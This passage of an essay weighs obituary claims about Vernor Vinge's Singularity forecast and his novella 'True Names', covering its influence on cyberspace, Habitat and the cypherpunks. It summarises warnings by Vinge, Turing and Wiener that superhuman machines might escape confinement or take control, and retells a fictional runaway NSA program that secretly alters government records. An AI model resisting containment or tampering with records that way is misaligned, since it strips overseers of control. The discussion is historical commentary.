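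Their other reason, which concerns the runaway, is that a language model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing from what it does. Making a better model takes another training run that people start. This is true of the systems they describe, but Vinge required that intelligent entities create more intelligent ones, not that a machine rewrite itself while running. An AI that could invent better ways to train its successor would meet that requirement.

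Riemer and Peter grant that AI models already help improve AI systems by generating training data, tuning prompts and writing code. But they say each of these improvements is still part of a loop that people start. By their account, AI was helping to develop itself in the summer of 2026 but not yet driving the process, and the runaway Vinge forecast had not begun.

Vinge's signs of failure have not appeared either. He expected a failure of AI to make demand for computation fall, but the economist John Quiggin notes that demand is growing fast as computation gets cheaper. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asks whether it is growing fast enough to keep total spending from shrinking. That depends on elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price drops by one per cent. If elasticity is below 1, total spending shrinks as computation gets cheaper, and the companies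 that built the data centres lose most of their money. Quiggin thinks it slightly more plausible that AI will transform coding and mathematics but leave other fields largely alone, and that the building boom will then stop. That would resemble the middle of Vinge's chain, where customers stop paying for better hardware, though it would come after a partial success in software. In October, Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, had joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, which would miss Vinge's window by about sixteen years.

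The human era has not ended, but Vinge expected it to end only after superhuman intelligence arrived. The Times therefore had its facts right in 2024 but gave its verdict on the forecast too soon. Popular Science had good evidence that AI was advancing fast, but not that superhuman intelligence had arrived. Its next paragraphs reported critics who thought even human-level AI was out of reach.

### A warning from an optimist

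The phrase "warned of AI" in Popular Science's headline fairly describes the 1993 essay, subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In it, Vinge wrote of his "rampant technological optimism" but added that he would sometimes prefer to watch the events he predicted from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

Vinge worried most that nobody could stop progress toward the Singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that "someone else will get them first". In his 2008 interview with David Orban, which Orban republished after Vinge's death, he added that suppressing a technology leaves it to elites and the military, and leaves the planning to "self-appointed experts". The argument from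 competition is strong against one country acting alone but weaker against an agreement among rivals, because Vinge did not discuss whether frightened governments could check on one another. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine safe by confining it or building rules into it.

Vinge wrote that if people can neither prevent nor control the Singularity, the outcome could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but it "may not be the scariest". He asked readers to think of the ways people treat animals. He also feared for the minds that people or their successors might create. A world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability. Some might do nothing but process signals, and others might seem very human, yet have a single-minded dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". In the USENIX talk he returned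 to the unpleasant jobs that might await such creatures, and referred the audience to his novella "The Cookie Monster".

He also did not think that intelligence amplification (IA), which he preferred, was safe. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He thought even an internet that woke up together with all of humanity could be a nightmare, and cited *Vacuum Flowers*, a novel by Michael Swanwick, who wrote one of the 2024 tributes. In 2010 he said that many enthusiasts found IA comforting because people who grow smarter might understand each step as it comes. He thought this might be true if the change was gradual, but said a sudden change would not be especially safe because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded".

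He found hope in people's freedom to set initial conditions that made some outcomes less hostile than others. "We are the initiators", he wrote in 1993. He compared this to triggering an avalanche with a small nudge, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. In his 2003 notes, he wrote that the chance of guiding events depends on how fast they happen. The worst case he could imagine there was an arms race between two countries, each with its own Manhattan Project for superhuman power, in which people surrender all judgment to destructive goals in the last few hours.

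At the Accelerating Change conference in 2005, Vinge said that the Singularity "could be catastrophic" and asked how to make the bad versions less likely. He put his trust mainly in the large number of people online. He told Orban that almost all of these hundreds of millions were "persons of goodwill", and that together they were wiser than any elite. In a 2012 interview that Legacy.com quotes, he bet that computers would favour liberty over tyranny, but said it was "not an obvious win in either direction".

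In 2010 Vinge offered a more practical reason for hope. He argued that machines might never overcome some of their weaknesses compared with living things, and that even if they did, a superhuman civilization should want to keep ordinary people around as "the all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. The argument is cheerful, but it depends on the machines seeing their interests the same way. He also repeatedly called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, which was optimistic only in comparison with nuclear war and the other disasters in the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Hour*.

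Vinge was troubled even by the best case, in which people became their own successors and lived as long as the universe allowed. He thought a mind that never grew would end up like "a repeating tape loop", and one that kept growing might lose all fellow feeling for the person it had been. He concluded that the new era would be too different to judge as good or evil.

### What others had already warned of

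Others had warned before Vinge that machines might take over. Samuel Butler imagined it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler in a 1951 lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might give a machine a purpose that wasn't what they really wanted, and that it might act too fast for them to stop it.

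Good also saw the problem of control, as his condition that the machine be docile shows, but he opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge wrote that recognition of "the cataclysm" had spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and he listed other people's books and stories on the subject, including *The End of Man?* by the physicist Hannes Alfvén.

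Vinge added to these warnings a date that most of his audience could expect to live to see. He also argued that fear alone would not stop the work, because competition would drive it on, and he described bad outcomes other than conquest and extinction. Good had described a machine that people would build deliberately, but Vinge thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it. He imagined them protesting that their earlier models had all been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

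## Whether "True Names" predicted the internet, cyberspace and virtual reality

The obituaries credited Vinge with coining the word "cyberspace", being the first to describe such a place in fiction, and predicting the internet and virtual reality. They often did not distinguish between these claims. A writer could invent the word without being the first to describe the place, or describe the place without foreseeing the internet, which most people use without feeling that they have gone anywhere. Virtual reality is also distinct, because a computer generates the surroundings that a person sees and hears.

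TheWrap wrote that Vinge had popularized the term "cyberspace". A San Diego report carried by the Los Angeles Daily News said he had made it a household word and helped inform Gibson's *Neuromancer*. The Guardian credited him with imagining an internet that had a dark web, hackers and trolls. Popular Science counted him among the first prominent thinkers to conceptualize cyberspace, and Legacy.com titled its notice *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024), cyberspace-pioneering sci-fi author*. The New York Times obituary, which Artdaily reprinted, was more careful. It said Gibson had named cyberspace in his story "Burning Chrome" and popularized the word in *Neuromancer*, and it credited Vinge with an early version of cyberspace itself, which it called "a virtual reality technology".

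The Times was right about the word "cyberspace", which Vinge (1981) never uses in *True Names*. His characters enter the Other Plane and call the network the System. His title and Gibson's coinage appeared together on the cover of a 2001 reissue, *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier*, which may be why TheWrap connected them. In a New York talk quoted by Vice, Gibson said he had rejected "dataspace" and "infospace" before writing "cyberspace" in red marker on a yellow legal pad, and that he was delighted it "meant absolutely nothing".

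### The story

Vinge dated the manuscript June 1979 to January 1980. He set the story at least half a century after ARPANET, the American research network, went live in 1969, so it takes place in about 2020 or later. Roger Pollack, who writes interactive novels in northern California, is secretly the hacker Mr. Slippery. Agents of the Department of Welfare find him by investigating artists and novelists, reasoning that some of them must have the talent to be good hackers. They threaten to revoke his licence to use computers, without which he could hardly get a job, and order him to help find a hacker called the Mailman.

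The Mailman communicates through an old-fashioned printing terminal and takes hours or days to answer. He has been altering government records and the programs that make decisions from them. Erythrina, one of the ablest hackers in Pollack's group, the Coven, guesses from the delay that he is an alien somewhere in the asteroid belt. Pollack persuades the government to give them both access to its computers, and they seize most of the world's processing power to look for the Mailman. Their battle with his chief defender, a program posing as a hacker, stops the world's communications and causes a depression. They win and realize they could rule the world. Erythrina calculates that they would have to destroy at least four major cities to do it, and they both give up the power.

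Weeks later Pollack fears that she has kept some of it. He takes a pistol to her flat in Providence, but the building's guards confiscate it. He finds a frail old woman who began her career as a keypunch operator. She tells him that the Mailman was a program. The National Security Agency (NSA) had tried to build software that would protect computer systems and grow more capable by itself. Managers cancelled the project, but someone left a copy running. It answered slowly because it needed hours of processing for a few seconds of self-awareness. She has adapted its core to hold her personality and is moving herself into the network before she dies.

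The obituaries and reference works mostly left this out. The Times called the Mailman "another warlock", and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls him a "possibly paranormal (or demented) colleague". The Engines of Our Ingenuity mentioned the runaway AI, but it also referred to "computer hackers that bring down governments". The only government that falls in the story is Venezuela's, and Pollack and the agents conclude that the Mailman was behind the coup.

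### Virtual reality at fifty thousand baud

Pollack reaches the Other Plane through a device called a Portal. He attaches five electrodes to his scalp, watches the trees outside and lets his mind drift. Like an electroencephalograph (EEG), the Portal records electrical activity in the brain, but it also sends back faint, ambiguous signals, which his subconscious turns into scenery. A row of stones across a swamp stands for a chain of programs leading from one network to the next. A wrong decision can throw him back into the real world.

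Vinge explains that this takes very little data. A typical Portal link runs at about fifty thousand baud, roughly the speed of a home dial-up modem in the late 1990s and far too slow for good video. Pollack feels water seeping through his boots, but the network sends only cues, and his imagination supplies the water. Vinge compares this to reading, where even a poor writer can evoke a whole scene in "a few dozen words of description". Unlike a reader, Pollack can act on what he imagines, and he loses the connection if he misinterprets the cues.

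In virtual reality as engineers build it, by contrast, a computer has to calculate and display every detail that the wearer sees. It stores a three-dimensional model of a scene, tracks the wearer's head and redraws the view for each eye many times a second. Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, demonstrated a headset of this kind in 1968. It showed simple line drawings that shifted as the wearer moved, and a mechanical arm hanging from the ceiling could track the head. Stanley Weinbaum had already described a fictional version in his story "Pygmalion's Spectacles" (1935), in which a pair of goggles gives the wearer a film with taste, smell and touch.

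Vinge therefore didn't invent virtual reality, and the Portal is a poor forecast of today's headsets. Boing Boing's phrase "full-immersion virtual reality" describes how the Other Plane feels to Pollack but not how it works. The closest real technology in 1981 was the text game, in which players read a description and type what they want to do. Vinge names one of these, *Adventure*, as a distant ancestor of the Coven's defences. By 1981, students at the University of Essex had written MUD, a text game that several people could play together over a network.

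The historian of computing Janet Abbate has written the fullest scholarly account of the novella's influence. In *True Risks?*, she credits Vinge with seeing that immersion need not take immense bandwidth. She also says he understood that a virtual world would need massive computing power, and that this is why the government has to open its computers to the hackers. The second point doesn't fit the story. Pollack can already enter the Other Plane from his living room, and he and Erythrina want the extra power to search the world's files. When they get it, they hear ten million telephone conversations at once, but the scenery doesn't become sharper.

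### The network and its users

Computer networks already existed when Vinge was writing. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, the internet of 1981 had a couple of hundred host machines, and few people could use them. Vinge taught networking, and his story mentions ARPANET by name, as an antique through which Pollack and Erythrina enter the government's files. He predicted that such a network would spread to nearly everyone and that people would live part of their lives on it.

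Vinge took the central situation of "True Names" from experience. In the late 1970s he was logged in anonymously to a computer when another anonymous user started a conversation through a program called TALK. Each gave a false name and tried to work out who the other was. Vinge finally said he had to go because he was "a personality simulator" and would give himself away if he kept talking. Afterwards, he wrote, he realized that he had "just lived a science-fiction story". "True Names" includes hidden names, attempts to uncover them and a program passing for a person.

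Many of the details have close counterparts in later life online.

| In "True Names" | Later counterpart |
|---|---|
| Hackers know each other for years only by pseudonyms, and anyone who learns a legal name can blackmail its owner | Pseudonymous accounts, and "doxxing", the publication of someone's identity |
| Pollack rents processors on satellites and sends his traffic through several carriers to hide where it started | Cloud computing and anonymizing networks |
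| Workers who can afford it live in the country and work by computer | Remote work |
| Shops sell "companionship" programs that become repetitive after a few hours | Chatbots |
| Hackers fake orders from senior officials to make office staff do absurd things | Trolling, and fraud by impersonation |
| Criminals launder money on a network where groups hide their meeting places | The dark web |

The Guardian's list is therefore fair, although Vinge usually calls his hackers "vandals" or "warlocks". He also made good guesses about hardware. The agents think an honest citizen should be content with "a few thousand megabytes of fast storage", or a few gigabytes, about what a cheap laptop had in 2020. His estimate that 98 per cent of jobs would involve a computer is probably too high for the United States in 2020, but not absurd.

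Some of Vinge's forecasts were comments on the 1970s. Pollack distrusts the government's standard encryption and prefers schemes that have "leaked out of academia" against the NSA's wishes. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards adopted an encryption standard whose 56-bit key was relatively weak, as Abbate explains, and academics were already arguing with the government over whether the public should have anything stronger. Vinge sided with the academics, and strong encryption is now widely and legally available.

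Other parts of the story haven't come true. Americans don't need a licence to use a computer, and people don't browse through electrodes on their scalps or see databases as ponds in a swamp. Vinge expected magical imagery to become a practical way of controlling computers, but it has caught on mainly in games. He also underestimated how well programs would converse. Pollack doubts that any program could fool a person for long, and the Mailman can do so only by answering hours late, whereas today's language models converse fluently in real time. Nobody has shown that these models are self-aware, as the Mailman is.

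Abbate also lists what Vinge and the other early writers left out: online shops with customer reviews, auctions, personal pages, photo sharing, wikis and children. Pollack orders his pistol from a sporting goods shop in Montreal over a data line, but shopping plays no larger part in the story. Companies hardly matter in it and don't collect data about their customers. Email is also nearly absent, which is odder because it was already popular on real networks. Abbate explains this by saying that these writers expected the users of cyberspace to be adult experts, mostly men, who would have little reason to shop there or post pictures of their families. This fits the Coven well, although its ablest surviving member is an old woman. But Vinge also writes that Portals are getting cheaper and amateurs are arriving in growing numbers, which doesn't fit as well.

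### Earlier stories

Several writers had imagined parts of this before Vinge. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), ordinary homes have "logics", machines with screens and keyboards that fetch news, messages and information from central stores. One faulty logic starts answering any question, including how to commit undetectable crimes. The story arguably predicts how families would use the internet better than "True Names" does, and Leinster published it 35 years earlier.

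John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) has a fugitive who rewrites his identity in government computers and releases a self-spreading program called a "tapeworm". Such programs are still called "worms". Abbate considers the novel the only comparable fiction before "True Names", but points out that its computers are only tools for changing things offline. In John M. Ford's *Web of Angels* (1980), outlaws tamper with an interstellar data network, so Vinge was not the first to make hackers heroes either.

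Vinge had also been writing about related ideas since the 1960s. The chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!" has a computer link to his brain. In "The Accomplice" (1967), someone steals time on a mainframe to make a computer-animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this "a remarkable piece of sf Prediction".

Unlike Leinster and Brunner, Vinge depicted the network as a place. Several people in "True Names" share a landscape that exists only on the network, and what they do there operates real computers. If that is what "cyberspace" means, he has a strong claim to one of the first full depictions. The Libertarian Futurist Society's claim that he was the first to depict it at all is harder to defend, because it depends on how many of these features a story must have to count as depicting cyberspace.

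### Did Gibson get it from Vinge?

Vinge published "True Names" about a year before William Gibson introduced cyberspace. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gibson, William* describes Gibson's cyberspace as a worldwide computer matrix that anyone who plugs in experiences as a virtual-reality labyrinth. In both writers' stories, outlaws enter a visible world of data through their nervous systems and get past its guards, so a reader might well suppose one writer borrowed from the other.

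Blustein (2003), on a personal web page, says Gibson refers to "True Names" in chapter 21 of *Neuromancer*, in a passage that seems out of place unless it is an acknowledgement. In it, an AI tells the hero that his business is to learn the names of programs, which their owners try to conceal, and calls them "true names". The phrase suggests a link, but Blustein overstates the case when he calls the passage a summary of Vinge's story, because Gibson's true names belong to programs rather than people. The idea that knowing a true name gives power over its owner comes from folklore, and Ursula K. Le Guin had made it familiar to fantasy readers in the 1960s. Even if Gibson did mean Vinge, he had already used both the word "cyberspace" and the idea in "Burning Chrome", two years before *Neuromancer* came out.

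Gibson himself named other sources for cyberspace. When McCaffery asked in *An Interview with William Gibson* what had inspired it, Gibson replied, "Watching kids in video arcades." He said he had looked into arcades on Granville Street in Vancouver and seen players so absorbed that they clearly believed in a space behind the screen. He said he arrived at the idea while writing "Burning Chrome". He also told McCaffery that he almost never got new buzzwords from other science-fiction writers. In 1994, Rosenberg's *The Man Who Named Cyberspace* quoted him as saying that when he wrote *Neuromancer* he didn't think he even knew anyone who owned a personal computer.

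None of these explanations mentions Vinge, but they don't rule out his influence, and Gibson's memory isn't perfect. In the New York talk he listed posters for the Apple IIc among his inspirations, but Apple launched that computer in 1984, two years after "Burning Chrome" appeared. Gibson doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he had read "True Names" by 1982, so the San Diego report's claim that the novella helped inform *Neuromancer* is only a reasonable guess. Two writers could easily have had the same idea independently around 1980, when arcades, home computers and text games were all spreading.

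Vinge also knew more about computers than Gibson did. A headnote to one reprint of *True Names* says that Gibson created an image so potent that people imposed it on real computing, while Vinge understood the technology and forecast it most accurately. Gibson readily admitted his ignorance of computers, which he said had let him romanticize them.

### Readers who built things

Vinge's influence on computer scientists is much better documented, because several of them wrote about it. Chip Morningstar and F. Randall Farmer designed Habitat, a graphical online world that Lucasfilm Games created in 1985, and said that hacker fiction, "notably" Vinge's novella, had inspired it. They put Vinge's face on its currency. Habitat ran on cheap home computers over telephone lines, so its designers had a practical reason to agree with Vinge about bandwidth. They argued that the interaction among the people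 in a cyberspace defines it more than the technology does.

Mark Pesce, who helped to create VRML, a format for three-dimensional scenes on the web, wrote that people had devoted their careers to realizing Vinge's vision and that "I was one of them." If so, "True Names" came true partly because it inspired engineers, which makes it less impressive as a prediction but more so as an influence. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* seems to have had some of the same influence. In an interview on BookBrowse, Gibson recalled that when people asked the builders of virtual reality what it was, they would hand over the novel and reply, "Well, read this."

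The evidence that "True Names" influenced Daniel Hillis, who invented an early massively parallel supercomputer called the Connection Machine, is weaker. In 1992 he recommended Gibson and "True Names" to readers curious about virtual worlds, but Abbate notes that he didn't say either had inspired his work. Many of the other testimonials come from the 2001 reissue, which was edited by Vinge's own editor, James Frenkel, so they are not a random sample of computer scientists.

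Marvin Minsky gave a speech about "True Names" at a science-fiction awards banquet, and then wrote the afterword for a 1984 edition. He was more interested in the story's magical symbols than in its network. He wrote that an icon shows what a thing is for without explaining how it works, so a picture of a door is useful to someone who knows nothing about the mechanism. He thought the conscious mind controls the rest of the brain in the same way, by choosing symbols for processes it can't see, and he therefore called the story "a realistic portrait of our own, real-life predicament". He also predicted that people would soon state what they wanted and leave programs to write the code. AI systems now do this, but Minsky made the detailed forecast himself and found only a hint of it in Vinge's story.

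Cypherpunks, activists who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, read "True Names" as a political text. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, read it in 1986 and connected it with the cryptographer David Chaum's work on untraceable digital money. Two years later he used Vinge's phrase "true name" in "The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto". New members of the Cypherpunks mailing list, which started in 1992, were encouraged to read the novella, and people on the list developed or promoted anonymous remailers and digital cash.

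May saw in "True Names" a market society beyond the reach of the state. Abbate thinks May misread the story, since Vinge's hackers show little respect for property and owe their power to skill and equipment. Leonard Foner, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, read it as a warning of the surveillance that would follow if the public lacked strong encryption. The ending also counts somewhat against May's reading, because Pollack and Erythrina have the state at their mercy but hand control back after deciding that their own rule would be worse.
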